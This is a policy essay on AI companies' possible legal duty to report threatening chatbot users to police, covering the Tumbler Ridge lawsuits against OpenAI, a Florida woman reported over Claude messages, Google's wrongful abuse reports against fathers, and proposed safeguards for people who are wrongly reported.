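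A good-faith condition would exclude malicious reports but few careless ones, since a nervous reviewer can honestly believe that almost anyone might be dangerous. A human review requirement would be easier to check, and most companies would comply because a review takes minutes and costs far less than a lawsuit. But if a company becomes immune as soon as somebody has read the messages, *C* is tiny again and the company still does best by reporting nearly everything. New York's county officials had to review every report under the SAFE Act, and they forwarded 98% of them.

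A more useful condition would be that the reviewer state in writing which facts met the legal threshold. A company that reported people without such facts would lose its immunity and could be sued. The limit on data would make each mistake less harmful, though it would not reduce the number of mistakes. A company that attached a year of unrelated chats to a report of a single threat would have no immunity for sending the extra material.

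A regulator would have to enforce these conditions by checking a sample of reports, because people who never hear about a report cannot sue over it.

A law could also protect a careful decision to stay silent. If a reviewer wrongly judged a user harmless but had recorded good reasons for that judgment, the company would not be liable. This would reduce *L* for the doubtful cases that companies would otherwise report to protect themselves. New York's experience suggests that this protection also needs a clear threshold.

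### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

No court appears to have decided whether an AI company can be liable for failing to report a user. The Tumbler Ridge cases may lead to the first ruling.

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that it knew the attacker was planning a mass attack (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). On 29 April, victims and their families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, including *Stacey v. Altman*, brought by the family of the education assistant who died at the school. Thirty people who were at the school during the attack sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the local school district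 filed their own suit on 21 September. By November, OpenAI and Sam Altman faced 41 suits (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's reviewers found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that company leaders overruled them. In the September suits, people at the school also allege that the decision came from the company's public relations side, under Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR in a statement carried by OPB that Lehane was not involved and that public relations played no part in the decision.

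Nobody has proved these allegations in court. The province also made some of its accusations without having seen the conversations. Its statement refers to "explicit, flagged threats" (Government of British Columbia, 2026), but the province's attorney general later said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026).

Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) describes the province's 39-page complaint in detail in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, and discloses using Claude, which is made by a competitor of OpenAI, for the research. The complaint lists eight claims under Californian law, with the same headings as the first eight in *Stacey*. Two of these claims relate most directly to a duty to report.

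The province's first claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn law enforcement. This claim relies on *Tarasoff*, so the province has to persuade the court to extend to OpenAI a duty that judges created for therapists.

The claim of negligent undertaking doesn't need that comparison. Someone who volunteers for a task can be liable for doing it carelessly, and the province alleges that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats. As Sharma notes, it is untested whether the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI to do this. Timing may also be a problem, because OpenAI set out its referral policy in August 2025, two months after it banned the account. The province may need to find an earlier promise or argue that the failure continued until the attack. OpenAI has described its process more fully than its competitors have, which gives plaintiffs more statements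 to use against it. If the claim succeeds, companies may promise less.

Other claims concern ChatGPT itself. The province alleges that OpenAI designed it badly, let a banned user regain access, and aided the shooting by continuing to provide the chatbot. These claims could succeed even if OpenAI had no duty to call the police.

British Columbia wants to recover public spending, including the cost of policing, health care and a new school. Sharma points out that the province passed special statutes for its suits against tobacco and opioid companies, but its complaint against OpenAI relies on no such law. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee also considers the legal theory new and the obstacles real.

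One obstacle to liability is proving causation. The province claims in its filing that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". But in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian explains that negligence plaintiffs in California must show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Showing that a call "could have" prevented the attack may not be enough. Both sides could cite the earlier removal of guns from the attacker's home, which the April complaints also mention, according to CBS News.

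OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. In its September motions, it said the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). It also argued that a California court could not compel some of the evidence in British Columbia, MLex reported. The families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some of them could recover little more than funeral costs.

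The choice of court could therefore change *L* a great deal. If *C* were $10,000, cutting *L* from $100 million to $1 million would raise the break-even threshold from 0.01% to about 1%.

On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist", and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument fits the claims about ChatGPT's answers better than the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police.

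OpenAI has made a similar defense against a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

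A fuller version of the November motion became public on 7 December. In it, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). These figures help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. They help less on the question of reporting, because so many refusals to one person could themselves have been a warning sign, though some may have had nothing to do with violence.

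OpenAI also says that after several safety messages, Van Rootselaar complained about the new model, announced a move to another AI tool and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If true, this is a small piece of evidence that stricter chatbots can drive dangerous users elsewhere.

The only notable ruling so far is the 3 December order to unseal the chat logs. The Canadian Press reported that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley called OpenAI's request for blanket secrecy "particularly inappropriate", partly because the press had already described many of the conversations. The order does not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to warn or whether the cases belong in California.

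### Lior's case for a narrow duty

Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, thinks courts could extend *Tarasoff* to AI companies. On this reading, the therapists had a duty because they knew of a danger and had a particular responsibility for the person who posed it. A company whose reviewers have read a user's violent messages knows of the danger, but it is less clear whether it has a particular responsibility for the user. Lior expects courts to decide that case by case.

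Lior argues that in one respect the duty would suit AI companies better than therapists, because a therapist who warns a victim breaks a strong professional obligation of confidentiality, while the makers of general chatbots owe their users a weaker one. But people may confide in a chatbot as freely as in a therapist, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* suggests that judges now take the privacy of stored data more seriously.

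The practical advantage of a duty to protect is more convincing. Many suits against chatbot makers rely on product liability, but Ayanian notes that courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product. Plaintiffs may also struggle to show what went wrong inside a model that nobody fully understands. In a duty-to-protect case, the court could instead examine what the company's staff knew and what they did about it.

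Lior wants to limit the duty to interactions that software has flagged as potentially dangerous. Tumbler Ridge is a relatively easy case on this view because OpenAI's staff had also reviewed the conversations. A company could comply by calling the police, restricting the account, or alerting an emergency contact the user had chosen in advance.

### Is an AI company enough like a therapist?

OpenAI points out that it is not a licensed psychotherapist, but this may not be decisive, because the *Tarasoff* court relied on the therapist's special relationship with the patient. In an October filing, Mark Stacey argued that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the attacker. If a court accepted this, OpenAI might owe a duty when a user talked about feelings but not when a user only asked about guns, even if the second user was more dangerous.

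*Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, treats *Tarasoff* as an unusual exception in tort law but accepts that a court could plausibly apply it to AI therapy apps. The post raises the concern that cars might then have to report drivers who seem drunk, and smart speakers might have to report people who ask suspicious questions. Manufacturers would have to watch their customers to protect themselves from lawsuits. The post also notes that people must take reasonable care when they do something that might help someone cause harm. The claims that ChatGPT assisted the attacker may therefore have a firmer basis than the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police.

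Another difficulty is how to judge a reviewer's skill. Courts judge therapists by the normal standards of their profession, but people who review chatbot conversations have no established profession, so a jury would have little to go on except the outcome. Lior concedes that it is unclear how reviewers could have the expertise to predict violence. Courts could adopt the narrower rule that Justice Mosk preferred in *Tarasoff* and hold a company liable only if its reviewers had actually concluded that the user was dangerous. That rule would fit the Tumbler Ridge allegations, but it would also give companies a reason to discourage reviewers from writing such conclusions down.

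Errors do more harm at an AI company's scale. A therapist sees a limited number of patients, while an AI company has millions of users, and Lior expects a substantial number of false positives. A few very large verdicts would lower the break-even threshold for reporting across all those users at once.

Liability could also penalize companies for scanning conversations. In the worked example, reviewers dismiss nine real attackers. If each led to a $100 million claim, the company would owe $900 million, while a competitor that never scanned would owe nothing under a duty based on actual knowledge. Lior thinks courts would probably reject wilful blindness as a defence. That would be fairly easy if a company had switched off a working system after a lawsuit, but harder if it had never built one.

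These objections are strong enough to rule out a broad duty to foresee violence. They are much weaker when trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a serious danger and managers overrule them without a good reason. The plaintiffs allege that something close to this happened in June 2025, so evidence of what the reviewers wrote may matter more than the comparison with therapists.

### Courts or a regulator?

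Victims can already sue under existing law. Courts can compensate them and can be good at uncovering facts. The lawsuits in California have led to an order to publish most of the chat logs, whereas OpenAI has asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review the privacy commissioner's demand for documents, as The Canadian Press reported.

But courts mostly hear about cases that ended badly. Jurors would know that Van Rootselaar killed eight people, and they would probably hear nothing about other banned users who hurt nobody. Hindsight can make an honest misjudgment look reckless. Immunity would add to the imbalance by preventing wrongly reported people from suing, so companies would be liable only for failing to report.

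Court-made rules also develop slowly and vary from place to place. Ten months after the attack, nobody knows whether OpenAI had a duty or which country's courts will decide. The courts and legislatures of California and Washington have set very different rules for therapists.

A statute could set in advance the threshold for reporting, who receives the reports and the conditions for immunity. A regulator could then examine a random sample of both reports and decisions not to report. It could fine a company for leaving urgent flags unread or failing to record the reasons for its decisions, whether or not anybody had died. These fines could be much smaller than a jury's award and still influence companies, because companies would be more likely to face them. A 50% chance of a $1 million fine costs a company as much on average as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 million verdict.

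Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of British Columbia, would have made reporting mandatory through provincial legislation, according to CJDC-TV. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to NPR that the only people looking at AI companies' safety systems are those who make money from them. A regulator would at least be an outside reviewer with no financial stake in those systems.

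A legislature could also make things worse by choosing a bad threshold and leaving it in place for decades. A regulator that fears blame for the next attack may punish companies more harshly for staying silent than for over-reporting. Publishing the rates of both missed threats and unnecessary reports would make that bias easier to spot.

A new law would also have to deal with existing lawsuits. If it set a $1 million fine but left families free to sue for $100 million over the same decision, *L* would still be about $101 million and companies would still have reason to over-report. The law should therefore protect a company from claims over its silence if it followed the required process, but not if it left urgent flags unread or overruled its reviewers without good reason. The drawback is that some victims of an honest misjudgment would get nothing from the company.

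That protection should not cover what the chatbot itself did. If ChatGPT gave an attacker useful advice about a weapon, OpenAI should have to answer for the advice even if it had good reasons for not calling the police.

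## What happens to people who are wrongly reported?

If AI companies had immunity, people they reported by mistake would have little hope of compensation. There could be many such people, since the company in the worked example reports about 12 harmless users for every attacker. Nobody seems to have tracked what happens to a group of wrongly reported people, so the best evidence comes from individual cases.

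### The woman who used Claude as a diary

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she was about to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Early the next day, she allegedly wrote that she had just got a new gun (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

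Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers read them and contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. She later said she uses AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff, Carmine Marceno.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, for 2 November. No outcome appears to have been published.

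Anthropic may well have been right to report her. In her messages, she named a target, announced an immediate attack and mentioned a gun, and few reviewers would have ignored that. Her comparison of the messages to a diary doesn't settle whether she meant them, because people also use diaries to write down what they intend to do.

But if she was only venting, what she typed led to a felony charge in four days. She had allegedly threatened the same sheriff's office that arrested and investigated her, so it had good reason to act quickly but was not a neutral judge of what she meant. By then, an appeal to Anthropic could have done little for her, because she had to answer the charge in criminal court.

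Such cases are becoming more common. This was at least the third chatbot conversation to reach the police since August, according to *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026).

### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

The police considered the second case a clear mistake. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals, and his wife sent some of the pictures to a doctor at a nurse's request. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark.

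Google's software flagged the pictures as possible child sexual abuse material. A human moderator reviewed them, as was Google's usual procedure, and the company then reported Mark to the CyberTipline.

Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs. He lost his emails, his contacts and the record of his son's first years. Google also provided his mobile service, so he lost his phone number and could not receive the codes he needed to sign in to other websites. He asked for a review and explained the infection, but Google refused within days and gave no further explanation.

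Meanwhile, the police had obtained warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his internet searches, location history and messages. They searched it within a week of the photographs. Mark found out in December, when copies of the warrants arrived in the post. The investigator had concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to reach Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked, presumably because Google had shut them off. This made it harder for Mark to give the police his innocent explanation.

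Mark sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore his account. Much the same thing happened to a father in Houston that week. A detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages to the paediatrician, but Google would not restore his account either. Neither father ever recovered his account, according to an update to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*.

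Google defended both decisions. Its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs, and a later check had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark no longer had the video and didn't remember it, but thought it probably showed an ordinary family moment.

The police corrected these mistakes more readily than Google did, perhaps because they could ask the fathers for evidence beyond the pictures. But nobody seems to have corrected the statistics. The CyberTipline counted both boys among the more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" it reported to the authorities in 2021, so two false reports raised a figure that looks like a measure of success.

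It is unclear how common such mistakes are. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023) quotes the Times as reporting that Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts in 2021 for breaking its rules on this material. Journalists have found only a few wrongful cases, including those of two mothers whose young sons had uploaded naked videos of themselves, but people wrongly suspected of child abuse have good reason to keep quiet about it.

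### Police visits and self-censorship

A police visit can be dangerous. Officers who have read a violent conversation may expect an armed attacker and instead find someone who is ill or frightened. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 law article in which Marks warned that software for detecting suicide risk on social media could lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary detention in hospital. The article was not about reports on chatbot users, and there seems to be no count of people hurt during police visits prompted by such reports. The Florida arrest was peaceful, but one arrest is little evidence about the risk over thousands of visits.

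Reporting may also affect people who are never reported. Richards and colleagues found in 2019 that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. The effect could be larger with chatbots, because some people confide in them to avoid telling a professional, or smaller, because many users don't know that anyone might read their messages.

Studies of government surveillance also suggest that people avoid sensitive subjects when they think they are being watched. Penney found that people viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Marthews and Tucker found that searches also fell for terms that users thought might attract official attention. In a later survey by Penney, most respondents said they would be more careful about what they searched for if they knew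 the government monitored online activity. The first two studies are stronger evidence because they measured what people did, although people's interests may also have changed for other reasons.

All of this evidence comes from analogous situations, as Cheon and colleagues acknowledge about the surveillance studies. They also cite two studies of chatbot users. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that people weigh privacy risks against benefits when deciding what to tell a chatbot. Tran and colleagues (2025) found that whether users accept disclosure to outsiders depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. The evidence makes it plausible that a reporting duty would discourage people from confiding in chatbots, but does not show how many would stop.

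AI companies could use data they already have to investigate whether arrests make people afraid to ask for help. OpenAI estimates how many users express suicidal intent each week, and could check whether the number falls after a widely publicised arrest. A fall would justify a survey, though it would not prove that fear was the cause.

### Which safeguards would help?

Human review is the most obvious protection, and Cheon and colleagues would require it before every referral, partly so that a particular person is responsible for the decision. Google already used human review when it reported the two fathers, but its reviewers failed because the pictures didn't show why someone had taken them. People reviewing chatbot conversations have a similar problem when they can't tell whether a user is writing a novel. Review probably works best for mistakes that a person can recognize from the content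 alone, such as a joke or song lyric that software has misclassified.

The company can also limit what it sends. Cheon and colleagues would allow only relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify the user, and would require police to use legal process to get more. A request for relationship advice from six months earlier should normally be left out of the report.

Limiting what a report discloses would protect the user less than it seems to if police could still use the report to get a warrant for the whole account. The San Francisco police obtained far more of Mark's private information than the photographs that prompted the report. A judge could limit the warrant to the dates and subjects relevant to the threat, at least until officers have spoken to the user.

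Cheon and colleagues also recommend telling the user about the report later, which banks are never allowed to do. A bank customer who learned of a report could move the money, even years later. Threats of violence are different because officers usually have to visit or question the person, who then learns of the investigation anyway. After that, secrecy achieves little, except perhaps to protect a witness.

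Google and Meta already have policies for notifying users later when a government requests user data in an emergency, but neither company applies these policies to its own referrals. American health privacy law offers a weaker form of notice. Patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures, including those that clinicians made to prevent a serious threat, but this helps only those who suspect a disclosure and think to ask.

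A law could require notice to the reported user within, say, 90 days, unless the police gave a written reason for delay. Cheon and colleagues would allow notice to be delayed or withheld if it would obstruct an investigation or increase the danger, and would require the company to record why. Someone should review those reasons periodically, because otherwise users whose notice was delayed could easily never be told.

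Telling people they were reported is most useful if they can then correct the record. The company, the police and any clearinghouse may each hold a copy of the mistake, and correcting one copy does not correct the others. Google did not restore either father's account even after police decided that no crime had occurred. It now reviews appeals in these cases up to twice and reinstates the account if an appeal succeeds, but Google itself still decides whether it made a mistake.

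A better rule would require someone outside the original team to decide the case again whenever the police clear a user. The company might still close the account for breaking its rules, but it should let the person download their emails and photographs unless the files are illegal. This matters most when a chatbot shares an account with other services, as Google's Gemini does with Gmail, because losing access to a chatbot alone is usually much less serious.

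Users also lose privacy when they appeal. Those who appeal to Google agree to let the company review their account data. The digital rights group EFF complains that Google employees looked through Mark's whole collection of family photographs, not just the flagged photo. An appeal about a violent message should not allow reviewers to read all of the user's conversations.

If the police find that a report was unfounded, the company and every recipient should delete the identifying details and the messages, because the report could otherwise mislead an officer who finds it years later. The authorities should offer the person a copy first. Pixel Envy's update notes that one of the two fathers recovered some of his data from what Google had given the police, so immediate deletion might have destroyed the last copy of his files. The authorities could also keep an anonymous entry recording that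 the report was wrong, so that researchers can calculate error rates.

"Unfounded" should be defined narrowly, so that it covers a novelist whom the police have cleared but not every case in which officers lacked the evidence to prosecute. Records of the police visits to the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home, for instance, could have helped someone assess a later warning. Unproven reports could expire on a fixed date, which the police could extend only if something new had happened.

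Finally, Cheon and colleagues recommend sending self-harm cases to crisis support or emergency services instead of the police. Suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions, and a police visit may frighten someone who mainly needs care. All the companies they studied except OpenAI leave open the possibility of sending these cases to the police.

This separation may do more good than any other safeguard, because suicidal users far outnumber people planning attacks. It can't keep the police out completely, because a crisis service may call them if someone is about to die and no medical team can get there in time.

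### Can words typed to a machine be a criminal threat?

Threats usually frighten someone, but the messages to Claude frightened no one until Anthropic's staff read them and passed them on. A message that only a machine received might not break a law against threats if that law requires the words to reach another person.

Florida's law seems broader, since it covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. Prosecutors could argue that Claude conversations meet this test because Anthropic's staff can read flagged messages. They could also point out that Anthropic warns in its privacy policy that it may share data with the police to prevent serious harm.

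The woman's lawyer could reply that she was writing for herself. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a U.S. Supreme Court decision on free speech, prosecutors must show that a defendant at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening violence. That would be hard to show if she didn't expect anyone to read them. Her comparison with a diary could matter a great deal in court, even though it is weak evidence that she was harmless.

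If the prosecutors' argument succeeded, a company's monitoring would help turn private writing into a crime. The same words would probably not be a threat in a paper diary or in a chatbot running on the user's own computer. The user's intention might be the same in each case, which is a good reason not to base guilt on whether a company's staff could read the text.

No court appears to have settled the question. Zhou's case didn't resolve it, because he pleaded guilty and police had also found messages he had sent to his former girlfriend. WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022) reports that police in Lee County, where the woman was arrested, had earlier charged Daniel Marquez with a felony over a text he described as a joke, but he had sent it to another person, a friend.

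The police can act even if the messages are not a crime. They can visit the user, warn a likely victim, and investigate any evidence of an attack. A company should decide whether to report someone based on the danger, not on whether prosecutors could use the conversation to win a conviction.

### Should a court approve any punishment?

Cheon and colleagues propose an extra safeguard for people whose only offence is what they wrote. A court would have to approve any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. Police could still use the conversation to prevent harm, and prosecutors could use it as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules.

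The model is an American law on records of drug and alcohol addiction treatment. Prosecutors cannot use these records against a patient without the patient's consent or a court order, because people might avoid treatment if their records could help convict them. Cheon and colleagues present this only as an analogy. An addiction clinic exists to treat people, whereas someone may use a general chatbot to confess a violent thought or plan an attack.

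Under their proposal, the judge could consider whether the company had good grounds for the referral, such as a serious and imminent danger to an identifiable target. The judge could also ask whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack. The three cases show what this would change:

| Case | Would the court have to approve? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The Florida woman | Yes, if the charge rests on the messages to Claude | The judge might want evidence beyond the messages, such as a recently bought gun |
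| Darren Zhou | Not for stalking his former girlfriend, but yes for any threat charge based only on his chats | He would probably still face prosecution |
| Mark | No, because he faced no charges and the report concerned photographs | None |

The proposal seems to work well for the two people who faced charges. It would not affect the stalking charge against Zhou, and it would make a judge examine the hardest question in the Florida case early. It would do nothing for Mark, whose worst losses came from a search and a closed account. Most people reported by mistake will probably never face a trial, so this safeguard cannot replace notice and a way to correct the record.

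Police should need court approval before they charge someone over the conversation alone, with a short exception for emergencies. If approval came only before a trial, the user might already have spent weeks in jail and lost their job. Police could still go to the person's home immediately to check whether anyone was in danger.

Prosecutors might also get around the rule by charging the user with something else. Suppose officers respond to a mistaken report and find illegal drugs but no plan for violence. Cheon and colleagues would let the drug case proceed normally. De Mello Barreto's stricter proposal would block such a case, but it covers only catastrophic misuse. For ordinary threats, a reasonable compromise would be to let police pursue other serious violent crimes but not minor offences that they found only because of the report.

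A stronger objection is that laws against threats let the police arrest someone before an attack, and an extra hearing could get in the way. But officers could still intervene under the proposal, and a judge could rule quickly on a short set of messages. If there was a real plan, officers would often find other evidence of it. The hearing would be most valuable when they found only the conversation, because the risk of punishing someone for a passing thought is highest then.

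The safeguard could make it reasonable to report more people. If a correct report does four times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, then under the earlier threshold formula a company should report anyone more than 20% likely to be dangerous. If limits on punishment halved the harm of a mistaken report, the threshold would fall to about 11%. Police would hear about more doubtful cases, but being reported would do less harm to the harmless people among them.
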